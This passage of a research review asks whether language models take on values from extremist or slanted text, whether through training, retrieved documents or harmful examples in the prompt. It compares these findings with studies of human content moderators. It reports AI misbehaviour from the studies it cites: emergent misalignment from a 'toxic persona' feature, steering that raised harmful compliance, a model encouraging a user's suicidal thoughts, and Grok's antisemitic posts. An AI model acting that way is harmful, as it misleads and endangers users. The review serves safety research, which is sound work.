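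Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, made a similar comparison for political views, using the base and post-trained (Instruct) versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam built the probe from 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, it scored the Republican one higher 93.5% of the time. Tam then gave both models the openings of 84 sentences, most of them about politics, history or science, and scored their activations with the probe, where a positive score is Republican.

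| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different features active across all 84 openings | 706 | 244 |
| Five features for partisan policy talk | occasionally active | never active |

The base model wrote in whatever voice the opening suggested. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union as if each organisation were writing about itself. It also wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster and that Donald Trump's presidency had been a disaster for the environment. The model appears to have been predicting what many different speakers would say. The Instruct model described each subject neutrally or listed arguments on both sides.

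Tam then added individual features to the models' activations during text generation. With a feature for attacks on Joe Biden added, the base model generated text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still generated a description of what the programmes were for. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

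The first half of that conclusion is well supported in one sense. The probe was trained on the Instruct model's own activations, so a model that writes neutrally can evidently still tell the two parties apart. It is less certain that the structure is the same as before alignment, because Tam did not train a probe on the base model and warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. Tam also notes that steering moved both models' scores equally, but that follows from the arithmetic, as in the example with two dimensions. The evidence is therefore the difference in the text, which comes from 12 prompts and one pair of models.

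The connection seems to have become much weaker without disappearing, so "cut" is probably too strong a word. In earlier work that Tam describes, amplifying the whole partisan direction, instead of a single feature, made the Instruct model write partisan text, though the model sometimes reversed its stance or invented political authorities.

### When a villain becomes active

Emergent misalignment is a clearer example of a disposition that shows up in a model's output. To find what it draws on in the original model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. Of the 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

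The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds in pretraining documents mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several other features concern sarcasm and had different effects. A feature for satire led to factual errors, whereas the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of crime but not to more factual errors.

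The original model needs something like the toxic persona feature to predict a villain's lines. After fine-tuning, the feature is also active while the Assistant answers ordinary questions. A model that has adopted a character may therefore differ from one that only knows it in when the feature is active, rather than in whether the feature exists. To look for adoption, a researcher would measure how active the feature is while the Assistant answers neutral prompts and compare the result with the original model.

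This measure perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. It also rose in models fine-tuned on data that was only 5% bad, even though they still scored zero for misalignment, so it could serve as an early warning. But Wang and colleagues chose the feature because it controlled a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about. A drift towards extremist politics might involve other features, and nobody has yet looked for them.

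These characters form very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* followed four traits through 17 checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a man called Alex who means to cause harm and asked what he would do in various situations. They did the same for a harmless Alex, then subtracted the model's average activations for the harmless Alex from those for the harmful one. The difference gave an "evil" direction, which they could extract after about 0.22% of pretraining. It may form even earlier, but the method doesn't work until the model can write coherently. Humour, another of the traits, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

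The evil direction kept changing after that. The first version had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one, and sadism became more common in the answers used to compute it. Preference training weakened the direction's effect, but supervised fine-tuning did not. In a second model, Apertus 8B, directions from before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on how evil the finished assistant was, so early directions do not always carry over. The effects are also modest. In one comparison of extraction methods, steering raised an evil score of 1.6 out of 100 by 10 to 13 points.

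A direction that appears so early probably does not depend on rare documents. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works better on precise facts than on tendencies.

### One measure of preference for the Assistant and a villain

The directions described so far represent kinds of speech or character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of preference. They distinguish descriptive representations (for example, that a task is about chemistry) from evaluative ones (for example, that the task is worth choosing). This is close to the distinction between knowing about something and favouring it.

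The researchers had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and estimated from its choices how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained a probe to predict these preferences from the activations at the end of each task's text. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured preferences at about 0.87. By adding the probe's direction to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracting it from those on the other's, the researchers could move the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

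Gilg and colleagues then prompted the model to be Damien Kross, a sadist who enjoys helping people do harm. His preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15, but the Assistant's probe correlated with his choices at +0.24. If the probe had tracked only what the Assistant likes, it should have predicted his choices worse than chance. In another test, they compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions, each with a reply already written. The probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower on average when the model was the Assistant and 1.15 higher when it was Kross. A baseline that used a separate text-reading model still scored them lower when the model was Kross.

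The task's score changed with the character even though its content stayed the same. This is the best evidence so far that knowledge and preference can vary separately inside a model. The direction seems to represent something like "good by the current character's standards". Steering along it appeared to make Kross crueller. It did not make the Assistant measurably more evil, but it raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and the Assistant's responses included usable radicalisation posts.

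The shared measure is weak, though, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences. In a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank under the Kross prompt but did not reverse, and steering did not work as it had in Gemma. Tests with political statements also gave mixed results. Prompts to be a Democrat or a Republican reversed the political preference that the probe measured in Qwen, but in Gemma the gap stayed large for the Democrat and nearly vanished for the Republican.

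A model prompted to play a villain is also only expressing the villain's values on request. The experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist is more relevant to whether a model adopts such values. The Assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the Assistant's preferences at 0.05, although each probe predicted its own character's preferences well (0.94 and 0.71). The Assistant's probe did better with fine-tuned characters in Llama 3.1 8B. It correlated at 0.25 with the preferences of a covertly malicious character, even though those preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.14. The two experiments differ in model, size and training data, so it isn't clear which result is typical.

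If the Qwen result is typical, a preference probe would fail on exactly the models that had adopted new values. Researchers could train a new probe on the exposed model's choices, but they could already learn most of what they wanted to know from the choices themselves.

### Detecting a topic instead of an attitude

Even a very accurate probe may have learned the wrong thing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one that studied GPT-4o) tested probes that detect harmful requests. Their accuracy was above 98% on requests from the datasets used for training but fell sharply on other datasets. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 29% of the harmful requests in a new collection.

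To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless questions. When GPT-4o rephrased the questions, the false alarms mostly disappeared. The probes also flagged 40–80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets.

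The models may still have a concept of harm, since a probe can learn whatever shortcut its training data allow. Tam found a similar problem. The Instruct model's average score was 0.169, slightly Republican, although its text was neutral. Two-thirds of that score was a constant reflecting the average of the tweets used for the autoencoder. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responds to numbered points and cited sources, a format more common in the Republican tweets.

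A probe trained to separate manifestos from ordinary web pages would very likely learn the movement's vocabulary, so it might react just as strongly to a historian's account or a reply to hate speech. A better training set would pair endorsements and rejections of the same claims in nearly the same words, as in the vocabulary-matched test. Researchers would then test the probe on a movement absent from training. This probe would still only detect whether a text endorses a claim. To learn what the model favours, researchers would have to apply the probe to the Assistant's own answers and check that steering along the probe's direction changes them.

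### Reconnecting what training disconnected

If post-training mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes when that knowledge appears in the output, something else can later change when it appears. The clearest case is fine-tuning on narrow data, as with the bad car advice and the Hitler biography.

A conversation can also move a model away from its default Assistant character without any training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and compared the activations. The roles differed mainly along one axis, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The Assistant was close to the consultants and reviewers. In two of the three models, "zealot" was among the five roles least like the Assistant, which is mildly reassuring about extremism. But conversations with emotionally vulnerable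 users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move the models away from the Assistant. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues limited this drift by keeping the activations within a normal range along the axis, and they report no loss of ability. However, the axis measures distance from the default Assistant, so if fine-tuning had moved that default towards an extremist view, keeping the model close to it would preserve the view.

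A snapshot of a model's activations cannot show how firmly training has separated the model's knowledge of extremist material from its behavior. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning an exposed model and an unexposed one on the same mildly slanted data and comparing how much of that data it takes before each begins to express extremist views. Nobody appears to have done this with extremist text.

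## What retrieved and pasted text does to a model's answers

Extremist text can also reach a model after training. A user might paste a manifesto into a conversation, or a search tool might fetch a forum thread and add it to the prompt before the model answers. Developers call the second method retrieval-augmented generation.

### Text in the prompt and text in the weights

Training changes a model's weights, while text in the prompt changes only the input from which the model computes its answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write the effect of such text as:

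p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, and *c* is the text that has built up in the prompt. Deleting *c* returns the model to the first distribution, because nothing else about it has changed. A slant that comes only from the prompt is therefore not value adoption, however strong it is. Knowledge from the prompt is just as temporary. The filtered models, for example, could answer biology questions only when given an abstract. But a slant can do harm while it lasts, and an agent that reads documents for hours may keep them in its prompt for the whole job.

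Stored memory extends the effect to later conversations, because some assistants save notes and add them to later prompts. Suppose an assistant summarises an anti-immigration pamphlet on Monday and saves a note that it found the argument strong. On Friday, its prompt includes the note but not the pamphlet. Deleting the note would still end the effect, but the user may not know it exists. The note's wording could also matter. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) found that a view generally influenced models more when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement.

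Training on a model's own outputs can make a temporary slant permanent. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that developers increasingly train models on their own filtered outputs. Suppose a model answers a question about refugees from a hostile set of search results, and the developer later trains it on the question and answer without the results. The slant then appears to be the Assistant's own, and training on slanted replies shifted models' defaults in the fine-tuning experiments. If the reply was polite, a hate speech filter would probably miss it. This route is plausible, but none of the experiments below tests whether a slant from a retrieved page ends up in the weights.

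### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Much of the research on retrieval is about whether documents make a model more willing to answer harmful questions. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Most models gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

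Most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies (81.8%) came when the documents retrieved from Wikipedia were all safe. Safe sets produced more of these replies because they were 18 times as common as sets containing a harmful document, which made up only 5.3% of the total. The model was still far more likely to give an unsafe reply with harmful documents (31.5% of the time) than with safe ones (7.9%). But even the rate with safe documents was about 26 times the rate without documents.

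An and colleagues read a sample of these replies and found that models sometimes used a document for the opposite of its purpose. One document explained why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and a model used it to write a misleading speech promoting denial. A model could presumably do the same with an article that rebuts extremist arguments. In other replies, models added harmful information of their own, although the prompt told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training covers direct questions better than it covers summarising sources.

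The effect varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe replies only 0.7% of the time when given safe documents. Gemma-7B seemed safe only because it was bad at the task, refusing 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

Adding relevant documents makes the prompt longer, introduces a dangerous topic and sometimes supplies the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these effects in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by choosing which documents to add. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions, on subjects including terrorism and hate crimes, under four conditions. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

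| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Random harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some correct answers were harmless because they only described historical events, so three automated judges rated harm separately from correctness. An answer counted as unsafe if two of them flagged it. Every model's rate of unsafe answers was highest when the documents contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, three models stayed near their original rate or fell below it. Phi's rate rose slightly, and only Qwen's stayed high. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the information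 and then supplied it from memory.

Random documents led to the fewest harmful answers in every model, so the length of the added text alone does not explain the harmful answers. But some of the safe answers were safe only because the model lacked information. When asked about a violent act described in a book, one model replied only that its documents were about gardening. It would probably stop refusing once the search tool found the right page.

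In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) concluded instead that the decline in safety is largely independent of what the model retrieves. They let five models search for themselves. On one set of prompts about bias, Llama 3.2 3B refused 80% of the time without retrieval, 50% with Wikipedia and about 46% with the open web. A version altered to suppress refusals still refused 74% of the time without retrieval. A safety reminder raised the refusal rate with Wikipedia back to 78%, though Yu and colleagues judge such prompts inadequate overall. Because these agents chose their own searches, most of what they read was presumably on topic. The experiment with random documents is therefore better evidence on whether content matters, and it showed a large effect.

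### Answers that follow the slant of the documents

A model that answers a dangerous question may only be too obliging. Questions without a correct answer come closer to testing what it favours. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) gave 16 models short scenarios that left out the information needed to answer. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers measured bias as:

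bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers

They then added ten sentences to each question, drawn from a collection of either stereotypes or reversed stereotypes. On gender questions, the stereotypes raised the bias score in all 16 models, and the reversed stereotypes lowered it in 13. Mistral's score was −2.8 percentage points without added sentences, 6.3 with stereotypes and −10.5 with reversed stereotypes. The models' weights stayed the same, so the added sentences caused the changes. The sentences had much less influence when the scenario stated who did what.

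Those sentences were crude, and a developer could filter out many of them. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested a subtler problem with 210 questions on 42 disputed topics. They added documents that made sourced, factual arguments for one side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after review, judged all 252 clearly one-sided and supported by their sources. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8. Each answer scored +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table shows the average scores.

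| Added documents as a share of the debate material on a topic | Documents in favour | Documents against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Four models from other developers moved in the same directions, though Gemma 4 moved only slightly when the documents opposed the proposition. The percentages may overstate how suggestible the models are, because each model saw only the five highest-ranked documents, and the added ones could make up more than 18.9% of those five. The prompt also told the models to answer only from the documents, so a model that was following instructions would show the same shift. But many real systems give similar instructions, and a fact-check of the answers might find nothing wrong.

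Balancing the documents worked much better than warning the model about them. At the highest share, a warning that the evidence might be one-sided reduced the scores only to +0.256 and −0.291. Choosing two documents for the proposition, two against and one neutral brought them to +0.153 and +0.038, and combining this with the warning brought them to about +0.02. Balanced selection suits ordinary policy disputes, but for a question such as whether a minority should have equal rights, it would reserve two of the five places for extremist arguments.

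### Long reading and argument

Geng and colleagues tested longer exposure by having six models read political material of up to 80,000 words, including *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*. Before and after the reading, they asked the models 51 survey questions and gave them tasks in which each action implied a political stance. After reading, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and 23.3% of its actions. GPT-5 changed 13.5% and 10.1%. When the models instead researched the web themselves, they changed fewer stated positions, perhaps because their research tools kept only short excerpts and summaries.

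These percentages count every change, including those away from the politics of the reading. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% of its stated positions, but its net shift was only 4.5 percentage points towards the politics of what it read, whether conservative or progressive. Some of the other changes may be noise. Kaplan points out that an unchanged model can answer differently on two runs, and recommends measuring that variation first. The net shifts consistently follow the politics of the reading, so they are better evidence of its influence than the total percentages.

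To find out which parts of the text mattered, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey topic. Masking did not consistently reduce the shifts in answers. In the test on conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers with the full text and between 83% and 90% with sentences masked. The researchers attribute the shift to the broader framing of the material. That may be right, but a political book has far more than 200 sentences that reveal its outlook.

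Argument had a larger effect than reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions. The figure rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Stated positions changed early in these conversations, while actions kept changing as the conversations went on. Geng and colleagues measured these changes immediately afterwards and did not establish how long they last when the conversation moves to other subjects.

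Models tend to accept an argument more readily when its position is close to their own. Wang and Koch asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented arguments for positions at different distances from each model's own. The models typically closed 30–50% of the gap when the new position was one or two points away, but only 7–24% when it was four or more points away. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and adopted distant positions more readily. In a smaller test with factual questions, distance made no clear difference for three of four models, and one of them, Qwen-3.7-Max, did not move towards the wrong answers at all.

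If models respond to political arguments as they do to these dilemmas, a manifesto in the prompt may persuade a model less than a moderately slanted article would. A long conversation might still move the model towards an extreme position in small steps. Wang and Koch's distance test used single arguments, so it did not measure this effect.

### Harmful examples in the prompt

Emergent misalignment can also appear without fine-tuning, when a prompt contains examples of the Assistant giving harmful answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether the harmful content or its presentation causes this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026). They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 other questions. The advice appeared either as the Assistant's replies to earlier questions or, in the same words, as documents to consult.

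Misaligned answers made up less than 1% of responses after the documents and were about 30 percentage points more common after the examples. The gap remained when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. For example, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model shown the examples recommended cutting off the person's social support, while the model shown the documents suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

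Documents could have the same effect if the prompt included an instruction to continue in the same manner. For the financial documents, this instruction raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68%. The same instruction with sound advice produced no misaligned answers, so both the harmful content and the instruction were necessary. A system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to none in 105 trials of each attack, although the researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat it. Labels therefore seem to work much better in a prompt than they did in training.

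Models also differed in which text they imitated. When told to continue in the same manner, Gemini followed harmful advice whether it appeared as the Assistant's earlier replies or as a software tool's output. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the financial advice appeared as its own replies, but less than 2% when it came from a tool. The experiments found no gap between examples and documents in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, so the weakness is specific to particular models.

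Kaplan's results are consistent with the finding on Qwen. Kaplan gave Qwen3.5-9B a prompt containing 100 exchanges in which the model appeared to have given harmful medical advice, then tested whether it would seek resources or power beyond what its task required. The model scored within one percentage point of its score after 100 exchanges with correct advice. It gave no harmful answers to the medical questions it completed, though it ran out of space while reasoning on 46 of 240.

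Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, by contrast, made the model's answers less aligned on the same test, by 12 points when it reasoned before answering and by 43 points when it did not. Graham and colleagues had also found that slanted examples moved a model less in a prompt than in training. But Kaplan tested the prompt examples only with reasoning on, the setting that hid most of the fine-tuning effect. After the harmful examples, the model also mentioned being tested in 75% of its reasoning on the test questions. The result shows that the examples did not change the model's answers when it reasoned first, but leaves open how it would answer without reasoning.

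A role in the prompt can have a similar effect even without harmful examples. Lu and colleagues also had models play one of their 275 roles for a turn, then asked them harmful questions. The further a model had moved from its usual Assistant character, the more often it answered harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. An extremist text that only describes a movement may therefore be less risky in a prompt than one that gives the model a role to play.

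### Grok's antisemitic posts

Several of these conditions seem to have occurred together in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

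xAI's own explanation points to a later change. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* describes one of these instructions as leading Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even when they were extremist. The prompt also told Grok not to follow mainstream opinion or the media blindly.

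On this account, users' posts supplied the extremist content and Grok followed instructions to match it. A similar combination made Gemini misbehave in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where neither part was enough by itself. Grok's own posts are also poor evidence of its values, because they were very close to what the prompt called for. A model that knew antisemitic rhetoric without favouring it could have written the same things.

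xAI went further, however. In the statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". This is probably too strong. The reported instructions did not ask for antisemitism by name, and models differ greatly in how readily they copy harmful text in a prompt. That readiness depends on the weights. Czopek also considers Grok's training a likely contributor, along with the material it gathers from elsewhere.

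Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports that, before xAI published its explanation, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested that the posts came from an early release of Grok 4 and that a real fix would probably require retraining. xAI instead removed the old instructions and rebuilt the surrounding system. If that stopped the posts, the prompt was the main cause. But xAI also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it, and an output filter could hide a tendency that remained in the model.

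xAI could separate these explanations by asking the same version of Grok neutral questions without the filter, testing every combination of with and without the old instructions and with and without extremist posts in the prompt. If the antisemitism appeared only when both were present, the prompt would explain most of it. If it also appeared when both were absent, the model would have a harmful default, and the next step would be to test how persistent that default is and what choices the model makes.

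The incident could also affect later models. Czopek describes Grok as trained partly on posts from X, where Grok published its antisemitic comments. xAI removed inappropriate posts, but users' quotations and replies may remain. Unless xAI filters them out, a later version of Grok could train on text that an earlier version wrote because of its prompt.

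## Whether human moderators and researchers come to believe what they read

Content moderators and extremism researchers read extremist material for a living, moderators to decide which posts may stay on a platform and researchers to study the movements behind them. Their employers rely on them getting better at recognising the material without coming to agree with it. People don't learn the way language models do, so findings about people are only suggestive for models. Still, some of these findings concern real extremist material, which very few of the experiments on models used.

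### What moderators told reporters

The idea that moderators come to believe what they remove comes largely from journalism. For *The Trauma Floor*, an article in The Verge, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, which moderated posts for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. Six moderators said that conspiracy theories were often well received at work. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, some of their colleagues began repeating claims from posts they were supposed to review, such as that a student who appeared on television was too old to be at school.

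A former auditor, whom the article calls Randy, saw so many videos denying that 9/11 was a terrorist attack that he came to believe them. He also believes that several gunmen carried out the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, though the FBI found only one. Another former employee had begun to question parts of Holocaust history. Hern (2019), in *Revealed*, reports a change closer to ideology. Moderators in Berlin said the hate speech and fake news they read every day had pushed some colleagues towards the far right.

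This is good evidence that a few people changed their minds while doing the job. Randy was describing his own beliefs and had no obvious reason to invent them. Reports about colleagues are weaker evidence, because the Berlin moderators were guessing at other people's reasons and one of the Phoenix cases is based on a casual remark about "the Holohoax".

Testimony can't show how common such changes are. About 1,000 people moderated content at the Phoenix site, and the dozen who agreed to talk to Newton, the reporter, were not a random sample. A Facebook spokeswoman said their stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. Five other moderators spoke well of the job when Newton visited, but their boss was sitting beside them. Nobody had recorded the moderators' views before they started, so there was no baseline, as when a model is tested without the original version for comparison.

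Even where someone's views did change, the posts may not have been the cause. One Phoenix auditor believed that the Earth was flat and tried to recruit colleagues, so a co-worker may have persuaded some moderators. Stress is another possible cause. Randy had post-traumatic stress disorder and slept with a gun at his side. A follow-up column on MacSurfer cites the psychologist Mike Wood, who said that research had not yet tested repeated exposure to conspiracy theories but had found that people are more likely to accept them when they are stressed or feel they have lost control.

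Some moderators also picked up offensive language. One, who belonged to an ethnic minority, told Newton that colleagues competed to send each other the most racist memes. He accidentally said offensive things in public and was alarmed each time, which suggests that he had not adopted the views.

### A controlled test with working moderators

Familiarity alone might make false claims more believable. People tend to judge a claim more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested this on moderators at TaskUs, a company that reviews content for large technology firms. Most of them worked in India or the Philippines, and all had been with the company for at least three months.

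The researchers used 48 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. During a work shift, each moderator rated how interesting 16 of the headlines were, then answered some questionnaires, and finally rated the accuracy of all 48 on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers chose the 16 at random for each person, so a headline that was new to one moderator was familiar to another. Of the 239 moderators who joined the first experiment, 199 finished it. The analysis fitted this model:

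rating = b₀ + b_V V + b_R R + b_VR V R + differences between people and between headlines

*V* is +0.5 for a true headline and −0.5 for a false one, and *R* is +0.5 for a repeated headline and −0.5 for a new one. With this coding, b_R is the average number of points that repetition adds to a rating, and b_VR is the number of points it adds for true headlines minus the number it adds for false ones.

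The moderators judged 45.3% of new headlines true, compared with 48.5% of headlines they had already seen, so they accepted roughly one extra headline for every 30 that were repeated. On the six-point scale, repetition raised ratings by 0.10 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15), while true headlines scored 0.66 higher than false ones. Repetition had a similar effect on true and false headlines (the estimate of b_VR was close to zero), so the moderators could still tell them apart about as well. In a real moderation queue, however, many of the claims that keep coming back may be false.

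As a remedy, Lin and colleagues then asked people to rate accuracy instead of interest when they first saw the headlines. They tested this on members of the public in India and the Philippines, and then on 239 moderators who had not taken part in the first experiment. The table shows how much repetition changed the ratings of false headlines, in points on the six-point scale.

| Group | People | After first rating interest | After first rating accuracy |
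|---|---|---|---|
| Public, India | 997 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Public, Philippines | 1,184 | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Moderators, second experiment | 239 | +0.09 | about −0.06 |

The last figure comes from adding the reported difference between the two conditions (−0.15) to the +0.09. When people judged accuracy at first sight, the gain in belief disappeared in all three groups. Without that step, moderators were about as susceptible as the public, so their experience seems to have given them little protection.

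The evidence for the remedy is strongest in the two large public samples. In the second moderator experiment, 50 of the 289 recruits dropped out, and the survey software did not record which condition they were in. More may have dropped out of the accuracy condition, since 105 people finished it, compared with 134 in the interest condition. The result still held after adjusting for participants' measured characteristics. Several of the researchers work for TaskUs, though the team registered its analysis plans in advance.

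It is unclear whether ordinary moderation is more like rating interest or rating accuracy. The Phoenix job gave moderators little opportunity to debunk conspiracy theories, although an interviewer on Public Radio Tulsa (2019) told Newton she would have expected them to want to, since moderators are supposed to learn how to spot such theories. One Phoenix moderator reviewed up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. His "accuracy" score measured only whether auditors agreed with how he had applied Facebook's rules, and a moderator can apply many of those rules without considering whether a post is true. Lin and colleagues suggest occasionally asking moderators to judge the truth of what they see, even when their decision doesn't depend on it.

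The remedy differs from the "false" labels that had so little effect on language models in training, because these participants had to decide for themselves which headlines were false.

The experiments also involved much less exposure than moderators get on the job. Participants had seen each repeated headline only once before, in the same session. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect grew with further exposures, so years of moderation could increase belief more, but they did not test this. They also did not establish how long the increase lasts.

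Believing a false headline about COVID-19 is a factual mistake, which is different from adopting a value. The two can be connected, since a person who comes to doubt the Holocaust has accepted a factual claim that neo-Nazi propaganda relies on. But a post demanding the expulsion of a minority may contain no factual claim to check, and asking readers whether it is accurate might not weaken its appeal.

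### Extremist media and support for violence

Research on radicalisation comes closer to measuring values. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes*, reviewed 53 studies. They separated radical attitudes, meaning support for ideological violence or willingness to use it, from involvement in such violence.

Only four of the studies were experiments, with 3,196 people in 12 samples. To combine them, the researchers used a standardised difference called Hedges' *g*:

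g = J × (mean of exposed group − mean of comparison group) / standard deviation

*J*, a number slightly below 1, corrects for small samples' tendency to overstate differences. The pooled *g* for radical attitudes was 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.08 would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 53rd percentile. The interval includes zero, so a single exposure may have no effect. In the four samples that also measured whether people had aggressive temperaments, exposure combined with high aggression had an estimated effect of 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25).

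Very little of this evidence concerns extremist material. One experiment showed people an Islamic State propaganda video about six minutes long. The other three used political news, violent wording in political messages, clips from action films and footage of protests. Wolfowicz and colleagues think the pooled estimate may be too low, because it rises to 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) without four samples for which only regression results were available. But those four appear to include the Islamic State experiment, so the higher figure would describe the effect of news stories and film clips, not propaganda.

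Experiments with real propaganda are rare, partly because it is ethically difficult to show people material that might radicalise them. *Understanding the Content, Context, and Impact of Far‐Right Extremist Propaganda Disseminated Online* sets out a plan for a more direct review, which would gather experiments comparing people exposed to online far-right propaganda with people who saw something neutral or another kind of extremist message.

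Most of the remaining evidence comes from surveys that ask people what they have seen and what they believe. The table gives the pooled correlations from the same review.

| Type of exposure | Radical attitudes | Radical violence |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 | not pooled |
| Passive exposure to radical content online | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Actively seeking or engaging with it | 0.22 | 0.28 |

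A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in attitudes. The figures for violence are similar to those for well-known risk factors such as low self-control (0.28) and having deviant peers (0.30). So exposure to radical content is a useful warning sign, much better than the amount of television a person watches.

It is harder to say whether exposure causes radicalisation, because nearly all the surveys measured exposure and attitudes at the same time. People who already sympathise with a movement are more likely to look for its material, and may also remember it better when surveyed. Wolfowicz and colleagues think it is perhaps just as likely that online material mainly confirms and strengthens views people already hold. A trait such as low self-control could also produce both exposure and radicalisation, if people who have it spend more time online and are more drawn to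 violence.

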